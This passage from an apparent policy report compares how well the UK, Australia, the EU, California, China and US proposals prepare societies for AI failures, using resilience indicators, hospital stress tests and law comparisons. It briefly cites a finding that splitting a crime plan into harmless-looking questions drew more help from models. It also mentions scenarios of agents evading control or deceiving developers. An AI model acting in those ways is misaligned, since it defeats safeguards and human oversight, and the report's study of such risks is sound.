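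Britain's arrangements are more general. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan's first year, explains that the department responsible for a subject day to day also leads on it in a crisis, much as in Norway. The energy department would therefore lead on the blackout, but another department is responsible for AI and data centres, where the cause would lie. If the two disagreed about what to disconnect, the Cabinet Office would have to bring them together.

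The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets out the duties of local responders and lets the government make emergency regulations in the most serious cases. The Act defines an emergency mainly by the damage it threatens, including disruption to energy supplies. Ministers would not need to prove that an AI agent had caused a blackout before acting, which would help in the first hours, when nobody knows the cause. They could probably use the regulations to order a British data centre to disconnect a customer.

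But the regulations are a last resort for cases where existing law is too slow or too weak, and the agent would keep switching chargers every ten minutes while ministers drafted them. The regulations also could not compel a data centre in another country, so if the agent ran in one, Britain could only block its connection at home or ask the other government for help.

The Cabinet Office is reviewing the Act and expects to report in March 2027. It has asked for views and wants "targeted changes". It doesn't mention AI in its account of the review, though elsewhere it lists AI among longer-term challenges and says it poses risks to the economy, jobs and social trust. The latest National Risk Register also covers failures of digital systems and national disruption to data infrastructure, so British planners already have to consider part of the problem.

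A few additions could cover much of the rest. The Act already requires utilities and telephone companies to cooperate and share information with local responders, and Parliament could extend that duty to large data centres and AI developers. The Cabinet Office promised new guidance for lead departments in autumn 2026, and could use it to specify who takes charge while the cause of an emergency is still unknown. The government has committed to a national home defence exercise in 2027, with participants from local responders up to ministers. Its planners could include a blackout that starts with a faulty AI agent in a foreign data centre, and measure how long participants take to find out whom to call.

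## How can a country tell whether it is prepared?

An exercise like the one Britain plans for 2027 tests only a few things on one day. A government also needs to know how quickly its utilities install security updates, how long its medical stockpiles would last and which firms let AI agents make payments.

### Measuring what nobody has seen fail

Disaster planners often have to judge how a town would cope with a flood it has never had. They can't measure that ability directly, so they use indicators of it that they can measure, such as the number of ambulances. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), or SCAF, applies this method to advanced AI, using three groups of indicators.

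| Group | Meaning | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society easier to harm | Reliance on online services | Few hospital beds, poor public health |
| Coping capacity | Resources for absorbing a shock, responding and recovering straight afterwards | Security specialists, patch adoption rates | Trained responders, medical stockpiles |
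| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less severe | Security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders |

The groups overlap. A country with few hospital beds is both more vulnerable to an epidemic and less able to cope with one. Gandhi and colleagues considered a more precise definition of vulnerability, the harm a society would suffer if it did nothing in response, but decided it would be too hard to measure. An earlier abstract for the project, also called *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, used "resilience capital" and "transformation potential" where the later paper uses coping and adaptive capacity, so the categories are partly a matter of taste.

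To choose indicators, an assessor first picks a risk and works out how it would cause harm. In an attack on a water company, for example, the attackers might get in through an outdated controller and stop the pumps, which staff would try to run by hand until a replacement controller arrived. The assessor could then measure the share of controllers without current updates, the number of staff who can run the pumps by hand, and the days it takes to get a spare controller. Other risks, such as an engineered virus, would need different indicators.

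The data can come from statistics, from outside experts or from questionnaires that officials fill in. Questionnaires are probably the cheapest, but they rely on officials to assess their own work.

### What the method found in Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried SCAF on Australia, using public data. The table gives some of the results.

| Indicator | Australia | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | 4.6 |
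| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Firms with at least 10 employees reporting cyber incidents | 30.5% | 19.5% |
| Government bodies meeting required security practices in 2024 | 15% | Not given |
| Legal requirement to screen DNA orders | None | Not given |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. Australian firms may suffer more cyber incidents than firms elsewhere, or they may be better at noticing them. In 2024, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government bodies met the required practices that year. Both can be true if the ranking is based on having laws and agencies, whether or not government bodies follow the rules.

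Other figures are weak stand-ins for what they are supposed to measure. Gandhi and colleagues measured the supply of security specialists by Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but most programmers don't work in security. Another entry is the B- that Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents when it compared the plan with NATO's standard. The framework also includes patch adoption rates, which would help show how long known flaws go unfixed, but the Australian results have no figure for them.

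Gandhi and colleagues didn't try to give Australia an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable data from other countries, so they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough. They concluded that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles, DNA screening, training for chemical and biological attacks, government security practices and cyber workforce. The list is useful, but most of its items follow from a single figure each and don't depend on the framework.

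A good score also doesn't guarantee that a country is prepared. Many of the Australian health figures come from the 2021 Global Health Security Index. The 2019 edition ranked the United States first, and about 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 the next year.

### How the weights can decide the ranking

Governments and newspapers like a single number, and Gandhi and colleagues mention total scores as one way to present results. This example uses invented scores out of 10. It scores robustness, the opposite of vulnerability, so a higher score is always better.

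| | Robustness | Coping | Adaptation | Average with equal weights | Average with robustness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.75 |
| Country B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, A scores (8 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 5.0 and B scores (4 + 7 + 5) / 3 = 5.3, so B ranks higher. If robustness counts twice, A scores (16 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 5.75 and B scores (8 + 7 + 5) / 4 = 5.0, so A ranks higher even though neither country has changed.

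The order switches if robustness counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other scores, and reasonable experts could easily disagree by that much. Small scoring errors matter too, since with equal weights, A would tie with B if an assessor gave A 4 for coping instead of 3.

An average can also hide a weakness in one area behind a strength in another. A's defences stop most attacks, but when one succeeds, patients depend on the country's ability to cope, which scores 3. A's government would learn more from that score than from its rank. Any published ranking should include the separate scores and a note on which weights would reverse it.

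### From a score to a release decision

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use SCAF before releasing a model. If a model has some hacking ability and a country is resilient to cyberattacks, the developer could give that risk lower priority there. If the country is vulnerable, the developer could choose different tests or make the model refuse more requests. Developers' risk thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, so SCAF would add information about the country where people use it.

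Preparation could make a large difference. Suppose a model increases attempted attacks on a country's hospitals from 100 to 300 a year. In a well-prepared country, 2% of attempts succeed and each success closes a hospital for a day, so the extra 200 attempts cause 4 days of closures. In a badly prepared country, 10% succeed and each success closes a hospital for a week, so the extra attempts cause 140 days of closures.

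But the calculation depends on where the victims are, and a hacker in a well-prepared country can attack hospitals in a less prepared one. A developer would therefore have to set its cyber safeguards for the least prepared country its users could reach. It couldn't enforce different safeguards in different countries for an open-weight model.

A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer indicators that make a country look ready. Two of SCAF's four designers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub at the time. That doesn't make the method wrong, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

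SCAF is probably more useful to governments, which can use it to decide what to fund. A government could also make a model's release depend on a particular indicator. For example, it could ask a developer to limit access to a model with strong hacking skills until 80% of water companies can install an urgent patch within a week. Anyone could check whether the companies had reached that target, but they couldn't check a general rating such as "high readiness" in the same way.

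### Scoring companies

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted SCAF to companies that supply AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, such as whether customers can halt an agent quickly and whether the company discloses incidents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

Microsoft's documents were strongest on resilience measures that also help sell products, such as security tools and identity controls for agents. They were weaker on emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed by an agent, and lines that the company promises not to cross. Yet risk thresholds, the indicator meant to cover such lines, had 25 matching passages, more than any other indicator, so counting mentions alone would have made a weak area look strong.

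The study measures what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does. Simons and colleagues propose comparing such results with databases of AI incidents to see whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. SCAF's country indicators need the same kind of check, because without it they are informed guesses about what helps.

### Do the measures work?

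The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage.

Studies of disasters, climate, health and business suggest that preparation can reduce the damage from technological failures and improve recovery. How far these findings apply to AI probably depends on the measure. A backup generator does the same job whatever caused the power cut, but a course on spotting fake videos may be out of date when the next AI video tool appears. Results can also differ between places, because language, income and local institutions affect what works.

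There is especially little evidence on unexpected failures that arise when AI becomes part of health care, finance or education. This includes evidence on whether hospitals could keep working without a shared AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a cycle like that of Bernardi and colleagues, but with a pilot before the full response. It recommends no particular measure.

It also includes results from a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries on how ready their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such surveys are quick, but they measure confidence, which may be higher in a country that has never looked for its weak points than in one that has found many.

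### Watching how people use AI

AISI's resilience team is trying to supply some of the missing data. It scrapes public websites, runs experiments in which people use AI in realistic settings, and develops risk indicators. AISI wants to know which sectors use advanced AI and for which tasks, including unapproved uses.

Its largest study from 2026 is about AI agents. Many agents connect to outside tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish many of these connections openly, so researchers can count them without access to companies' private records. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 73,338 possible MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. An AI model narrowed these to 19,388 genuine servers with 177,436 tools, and sorted the tools by whether they read information,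 analyse it or take action. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software and other IT work accounted for about 90% of downloads. Payments are a much smaller area but grew quickly. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the research, counts 46 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. Many handled cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

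AISI carried out the project with the Bank of England. The result matters to a central bank because many agents withdrawing money at once could cause a bank run. Stein notes that such risks are still mostly theoretical.

The method gives early warning of which areas agents are moving into, but it is a poor measure of how much a country depends on them. Stein had download figures for only a fifth of the servers, and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the tool. The figures also leave out copies that companies store internally, and they overrepresent software developers. They don't show which banks or hospitals would be in trouble if their agents stopped, so a government would have to ask them directly.

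AISI has also studied how much text-based models would help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026) found that the models gave minimal practical help with complex crimes, though open-weight models without safeguards gave substantially more. Splitting a plan into harmless-looking questions got more help than asking openly. The study doesn't cover the more capable models released since.

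A government needs to know how much crime there is, and measuring what a model could contribute to a crime doesn't show that. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains why the amount is hard to measure. Fraudsters hide what they do, and reports of fraud don't always specify which model they used or how well existing defences performed. Banks and police could fill part of the gap by recording which check failed in each case, even when they can't identify the model.

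AISI found an inexpensive way to test for emotional dependence on AI, by observing how users reacted when a companion app went down. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, over a third of 2,028 people surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, but that figure doesn't show how many would struggle without it. When the companion app CharacterAI went down, negative posts spiked on a Reddit forum about the app, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post on such a forum are probably keener than most users, so the posts show that dependence exists but not how common it is. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) extends this approach to several apps and examines whether users' reactions depend on what changed and how the company handled it.

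### Switching it off to see what happens

Accidental failures can test institutions in the same way. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted Australia's banks, airlines, police and telephone companies and cost over A$1 billion. Gandhi and colleagues cite the outage as a sign of Australia's exposure to foreign technology, but their results don't include how long each organisation took to recover. Recovery times would be better evidence of coping capacity than the number of programmers on GitHub.

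A government can test its preparedness before an accident happens. The cheapest way is to have officials talk through an imaginary crisis, as in RAND's exercises. But a discussion can't show whether a nurse can still calculate a dose without software. Testing that requires switching the software off, much as Norway deliberately jams satellite signals at Andøya.

A country can then use the results of live tests in a stress test, which calculates the effects of a failure too dangerous to stage. Suppose a country has 100 hospitals of equal size, and 60 of them use the same AI supplier. In a live test, a few of these hospitals manage to treat half their usual number of patients without the AI. The other 40 hospitals can each take 10% more patients than usual. If the supplier fails, the country can treat as many patients as 74 hospitals normally do (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.1), so about a quarter go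 untreated. If training let the 60 hospitals treat 80% of their usual number without the AI, the total would rise to 92. A health minister could compare the cost of that training with the number of extra patients treated.

Testers should record the lowest level a service falls to, as well as its recovery time and total loss, because recovery time alone can mislead. Suppose one hospital drops to 50% of its normal work and climbs steadily back to 100% in 2 days, while another drops only to 90% but takes 20 days to climb steadily back. The first loses half a day's work in total (an average shortfall of 25% over 2 days) and the second loses a full day's (5% over 20 days), so the first looks better on both recovery time and total loss. But if emergency care needs at least 60% of normal capacity, the first hospital is below that level for almost 10 hours and the second never is.

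A hospital that knows the date of a test can bring in extra staff and look more prepared than it is. A surprise test is more realistic but could hurt patients. A sensible compromise is to start with plenty of notice in one department, then shorten the notice as staff improve. Repeating the test also shows whether the hospital fixed what went wrong the first time, which most indicators of adaptive capacity can't show.

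*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents. A country can partly avoid this problem by testing how well it copes with the loss of a service, whatever the cause. But such tests don't prepare a hospital for an AI system that keeps running and gives subtly wrong advice, so testers should sometimes give staff a few false recommendations, under supervision, and count how many they catch.

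AISI plans to stress-test possible remedies to find out which work in practice. As of late October 2026, its blog lists many tests of models and their safeguards, but none of how a hospital or power company copes without AI.

### When nothing happens

Prevention is harder to test than recovery because, when it works, there is little to observe. For example, governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the Y2K bug before the year 2000. Few important systems failed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

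Years without a catastrophic attack are weak evidence that a country is prepared. If the chance of an attack is 10% each year and the country's defences do nothing, it still has a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the chance is 1% a year, it would take about 300 years for the probability of avoiding an attack by luck to fall to about 5%, and AI changes too quickly for anyone to wait that long.

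A government can learn more about its defences by testing them with simulated attacks. For example, it could send 50 disguised but harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many they flag. If they flagged 45, the true detection rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. This gives a usable figure within weeks, though a real attacker might use a disguise that the testers hadn't thought of.

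A country can also learn from failed attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google's Big Sleep, an AI tool that looks for software flaws, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025. People could count that as a success because there was evidence that attackers were trying to use the flaw. Most prevented attacks leave no such evidence, so a count of foiled attacks will miss much of what a defence achieves. The count can also rise because there are more attackers.

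A government can test a defence against common attacks, such as ransomware, by introducing it in stages. If it has money to protect 100 of 200 small water companies this year, it could choose the first 100 at random and compare their break-ins and recovery times with those of the rest, which would have had to wait anyway. This method can't measure protection against an attack that might come once in fifty years. For those attacks, a government has to rely on test orders, live tests and stress tests, and keep paying for defences that may never have a visible success.

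## How does the doctrine fit with existing AI laws and risk frameworks?

Several existing AI laws and frameworks cover societal harm, at least on paper, but most of their duties fall on the companies that develop the most capable models. They contain much less about the hospitals, banks and power companies that come to depend on those models. If a stress test showed that the failure of one AI supplier would leave a quarter of patients untreated, a health minister might find no law that makes anyone responsible for fixing the problem.

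Two of the main instruments, the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), are laws. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, and developers write their own frontier safety frameworks. In China, a standards committee called National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity prepared the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The table also includes two American proposals, Part 1 of the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in November without an author's name.

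| Instrument | Whom it protects | Which harms count | Who must act | What happens after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules (law) | People in the EU, its market and society as a whole | Large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of those models | Providers report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them |
| SB 53 (law) | People and property | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident | Frontier developers | Developers report to the state, which can fine large ones for violations |
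| NIST framework (voluntary) | People, organisations and ecosystems | Almost any | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Organisations respond, recover and tell those affected |
| Developers' frameworks (self-written) | The public | Severe harms that the developer selects | The developer | The developer investigates and changes its safeguards |
| China's framework (guidance) | People and society | Risks inside AI systems, risks from their use, and secondary risks | Developers, deployers, operators and users | Penalties come from other laws |
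| Anthropic's Part 1 (proposal) | The public | Catastrophic harm in four categories | Large frontier developers | Developers report within 15 days, and an agency could fine or restrict them |
| Unsigned US framework (proposal) | The public and national security | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Frontier developers and defence contractors | Defence contractors that hid serious risks could be liable |

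### What Europe means by systemic risk

The AI Act comes closest to Smuha's idea of societal harm. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (quoted in Singhal, 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

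The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider then has to evaluate the model, attack it in tests, reduce any systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

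The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with them. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This report's earlier example of a chatbot swinging an election could count as harmful manipulation, even though no voter could prove an injury.

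Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to critical sectors. A conscientious provider could therefore examine how many hospitals rely on its model. Another could focus on the four specified risks and conclude that an outage isn't "specific to high-impact capabilities", since a simple program can also crash. The second reading is narrow, but the wording partly supports it.

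A different part of the Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting emergency patients, and extends duties to the organisation that uses the system. A hospital would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

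### California's threshold

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as murder or theft.

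Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The Office of Emergency Services also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and it is the only agency in the table that spends most of its time on disasters. But its information about AI comes mainly from developers, and the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death caused by loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

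SB 53 is partly an attempt to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma behind it: a government that regulates AI early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi concludes that California still needs better evaluators and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the paper's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the emergency office.

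Thresholds based on training compute also become outdated quickly. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with less than half the compute set by the EU's threshold, while the first version of GPT-4, a weaker model, exceeded it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but California would have to change its definition to cover one.

### NIST's wide net

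NIST's framework, published in January 2023, groups harms into those that affect people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to society, such as damage to democratic participation. "Ecosystem" covers the natural environment and connected systems such as supply chains and global finance, so a failure that spread from one bank's AI to other banks would count as harm to an ecosystem.

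The framework divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that followed it would decide who is responsible for its AI, work out where the AI could cause harm, test for that harm, and act on the results. The framework's detailed outcomes include contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers, and a way to disengage a system that doesn't work as intended. Both are very close to what a hospital would be expected to have under a societal safety doctrine.

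The framework is voluntary and written for one organisation at a time. A hospital can map its own suppliers perfectly and still not know that every other hospital in the region depends on one of them.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies share a method that starts with a capability threshold. A developer might decide that a model needs stronger protection if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If tests suggest that a new model has reached the threshold, the developer has to guard the weights more closely and restrict what users can get from the model.

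The laws have begun to shape AI companies' safety frameworks. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover the four risks specified in the Code of Practice: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework also has a procedure for "critical safety incidents", the term used in SB 53. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a phrase also used in the AI Act.

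Common terms make companies easier to compare, but they also spread the same omissions. A developer can now get most of its list of risks from the law, though lawmakers took much of that list from developers. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework based on the Code and SB 53 that any company may copy, but warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

Singhal argues that these frameworks deliver security rather than safety. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's values. In a frontier safety framework, however, the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. A model used in a hospital can stay within every limit its developer set while the hospital becomes more dangerous.

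This is convincing about who decides, but it doesn't show that the frameworks are ineffective, a question Singhal leaves open. Keeping a model away from dangerous tools lowers the risk to the public, whatever the practice is called. The more important point for a doctrine is that no one has asked these companies how much hospital disruption a country will accept, and none of them is in a position to answer.

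### China's broader list

The Chinese framework divides risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise from its use, and secondary risks. Its guidelines address model developers, application developers and deployers, application operators, and application users. Its appendices cover grading risks and managing AI agents. The framework is guidance rather than law, so a breach has no penalty of its own.

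National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity released earlier editions in 2024 and 2025. The preface to the new edition says that AI is now moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, cyberattacks are becoming more automated, and risks in computer networks are spreading into the physical world. It also warns that AI may improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people can't foresee or control.

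This is closer in scope to a societal doctrine than SB 53 is, because it includes advice for service operators as well as model developers. But broad advice can leave an operator with a long list and no idea what to do first. A hospital manager would benefit more from a single binding instruction to practise working without the AI system once a year.

### Two American proposals

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June 2026, the day before OpenAI published its federal blueprint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

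Anthropic would start from California's definition of catastrophic risk and add much more scrutiny. Its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report every six months covering the models they sell and any much riskier ones they use internally. An independent evaluator would see the full version, question the developer, and publish an opinion on whether the report was right.

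A company might choose the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Anthropic would also count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury. This is an improvement because people can act on a report of stolen weights before anyone uses them.

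The proposal is less definite about stopping a dangerous model. One option would let the agency act only through a court, and only on specified violations such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. These limits would protect developers from an official with a grudge. They would also prevent the agency from acting on its own judgment that an evaluator had missed something.

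*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* relies more on the government. It has three parts:

- NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and other agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with the safeguards that each level requires.
- Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to models and facilities.
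- AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to pass independent tests, and contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

The document is unsigned, so a reader can't tell whose interests it might serve, but it is modeled on well-known systems. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and a laboratory that handles Ebola needs sealed suits and filtered air that a school laboratory doesn't. The Department of Energy categorizes nuclear facilities by how far the consequences of an accident could reach. Category 1 facilities could do significant harm beyond the site, while the significant effects of an accident at a category 3 facility would be local.

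That idea of reach could be useful for AI, but the proposal would apply its scale to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model of modest ability would presumably get a low hazard level, even if 60 hospitals couldn't work without it. Yet it might do more damage to the country than a stronger model with a few hundred users. A scale for societal safety would need a second number to measure how much people and institutions depend on a model.

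Congress is considering similar ideas. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, and the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

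### Where the rules intervene

The levees around New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina, so the United States reasonably spent $14.5 billion on a flood-control system for the city. But weak public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and better levees don't fix those problems.

AI rules that start from the most obvious hazard can miss other ways to prevent harm. An alternative is to start from the harm and work backwards. For a patient to go untreated because an AI service fails, three things have to happen: the service stops, the staff can't do its work by hand, and no other hospital has room. Testing the model only helps with the first. Training nurses to do the work by hand helps with the second, and keeping spare beds at other hospitals helps with the third, and neither requires knowing how the model works.

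SB 53, the Code of Practice, developers' frameworks and both American proposals apply mainly to the model and the company that makes it. The AI Act's high-risk rules, NIST's framework and the Chinese guidelines also cover organisations that use AI. US federal agencies must assess their own high-risk uses too, so a veterans' hospital has duties that a private hospital doesn't. Hardly anything in the table covers the connections between organisations, such as sixty hospitals sharing one supplier.

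It makes sense to concentrate on developers because there are few of them, they can afford the work, and, as Singhal points out, a flaw in a model reaches every user at once unless something downstream catches it. But since downstream checks could catch such a flaw, there is reason to fund them too. A developer is also badly placed to judge what happens on a hospital ward, because it knows its model but not the hospital's staffing, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

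### Sixty hospitals on a Monday morning

Suppose a software company sells a clinical assistant to 60 of a country's 100 hospitals. The assistant summarises records, drafts notes and orders tests, and it runs on a foreign developer's frontier model. Then the developer updates the model, and the assistant stops working at all 60 hospitals for three days.

With the figures from the earlier stress test, the country's hospitals can treat only 74% of their usual patients. If they normally treat 20,000 a day, about 15,600 people go untreated over the three days. Most can wait, but if the delay seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them, that is about 16 people.

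SB 53 wouldn't apply to this outage. The sixteen deaths are below its threshold of 50, but even 60 wouldn't qualify, because the model didn't help with a weapon, attack anyone or escape control. If an AI agent had caused the same outage by hacking the supplier without human oversight, it could have legally counted as a catastrophe if more than 50 people had died or been seriously injured.

In the EU, the developer might have to report the failure, depending on what happened to the patients. The AI Act counts an AI malfunction as a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health. Signatories of the Code have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health. Disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, but only if it is "serious and irreversible", which this outage probably wasn't, since it ended on Thursday. If the hospitals had coped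 without anyone being hurt, the developer probably would not have had to report a near miss that affected most of the country.

The European rule that fits best is the NIS2 directive, which is about cybersecurity rather than AI. It covers larger health-care providers and counts any event that compromises the availability of their services as an incident, whatever the cause. These providers must have plans for continuity and backups, consider the security of their suppliers, and send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

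The remaining instruments would do little. A bad update is outside developers' frameworks, which cover severe misuse and loss of control, and outside the four categories in Anthropic's Part 1. Examiners under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* might notice that the developer tests its updates carelessly, but their job would be limited to national security. A hospital that had followed NIST's framework would have a contingency plan, but a hospital that hadn't might have one too.

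Compensation would be patchy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective AI assistant could claim under the directive, but a hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of cancelled operations and would have to rely on its contract. Singhal notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

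The table shows what would be left to do in an EU country.

| What the country needs | What the rules already provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| To know that 60 hospitals share one model | Each hospital considers its own suppliers | A national count that includes the suppliers' suppliers |
| Staff who can work without the assistant | A continuity plan in each hospital | A live test with the AI switched off |
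| Warning before a risky update | Whatever the contract promises | A duty on the developer to warn, and a way to return to the old version |
| News of the failure | Hospitals warn the authority, and the developer may have to report | A warning to everyone else who uses the model |
| An order for restoring service | Nothing specific | A decision on who comes first |

Finance shows that a country can fill the first gap. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that too many banks depend on, and supervise those suppliers directly. Nothing in the table does this for hospitals. The same method would probably work for them, though hospitals have fewer staff to maintain a register.

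### Above the rules, between them, or neither

One view is that a doctrine should set the priorities for all these instruments. The last row of the hospital table is the best argument for it. If the same developer also serves the payment system and the ambulance service, somebody has to choose which it restores first. No single-sector regulator can make that choice, and the developer would probably base it on its contracts. Raieste and colleagues try to settle such questions beforehand with a capped list of functions that must not fail.

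A doctrine at this level would have little power of its own. A national government can't use one to change the duties that the AI Act places on model providers, and a US federal policy document wouldn't bind California. A doctrine could bind ministries and guide public spending, though Norway's audits suggest that even this needs persistent follow-up.

On a more modest view, the doctrine is a list of fixes to existing laws. Legislators could extend the supplier registers to health care, require reports of near misses, and delete the word "irreversible". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) takes a broadly similar approach. It calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, and for investment in societal resilience and in the response when safeguards fail. Microsoft sells AI, and it would suit the company if governments built on existing industry practices,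 as it asks them to. But mandatory testing would also bind Microsoft if it develops such models.

Repairs are quick and can be specific, and a minister can check whether they have happened. But people tend to repair the gaps they already know about. The Code, OpenAI's framework and most of the American proposals list the same few risks. Someone who looked only for gaps in those lists might spend years tightening the rules on biological weapons before considering how a hospital operates day to day.

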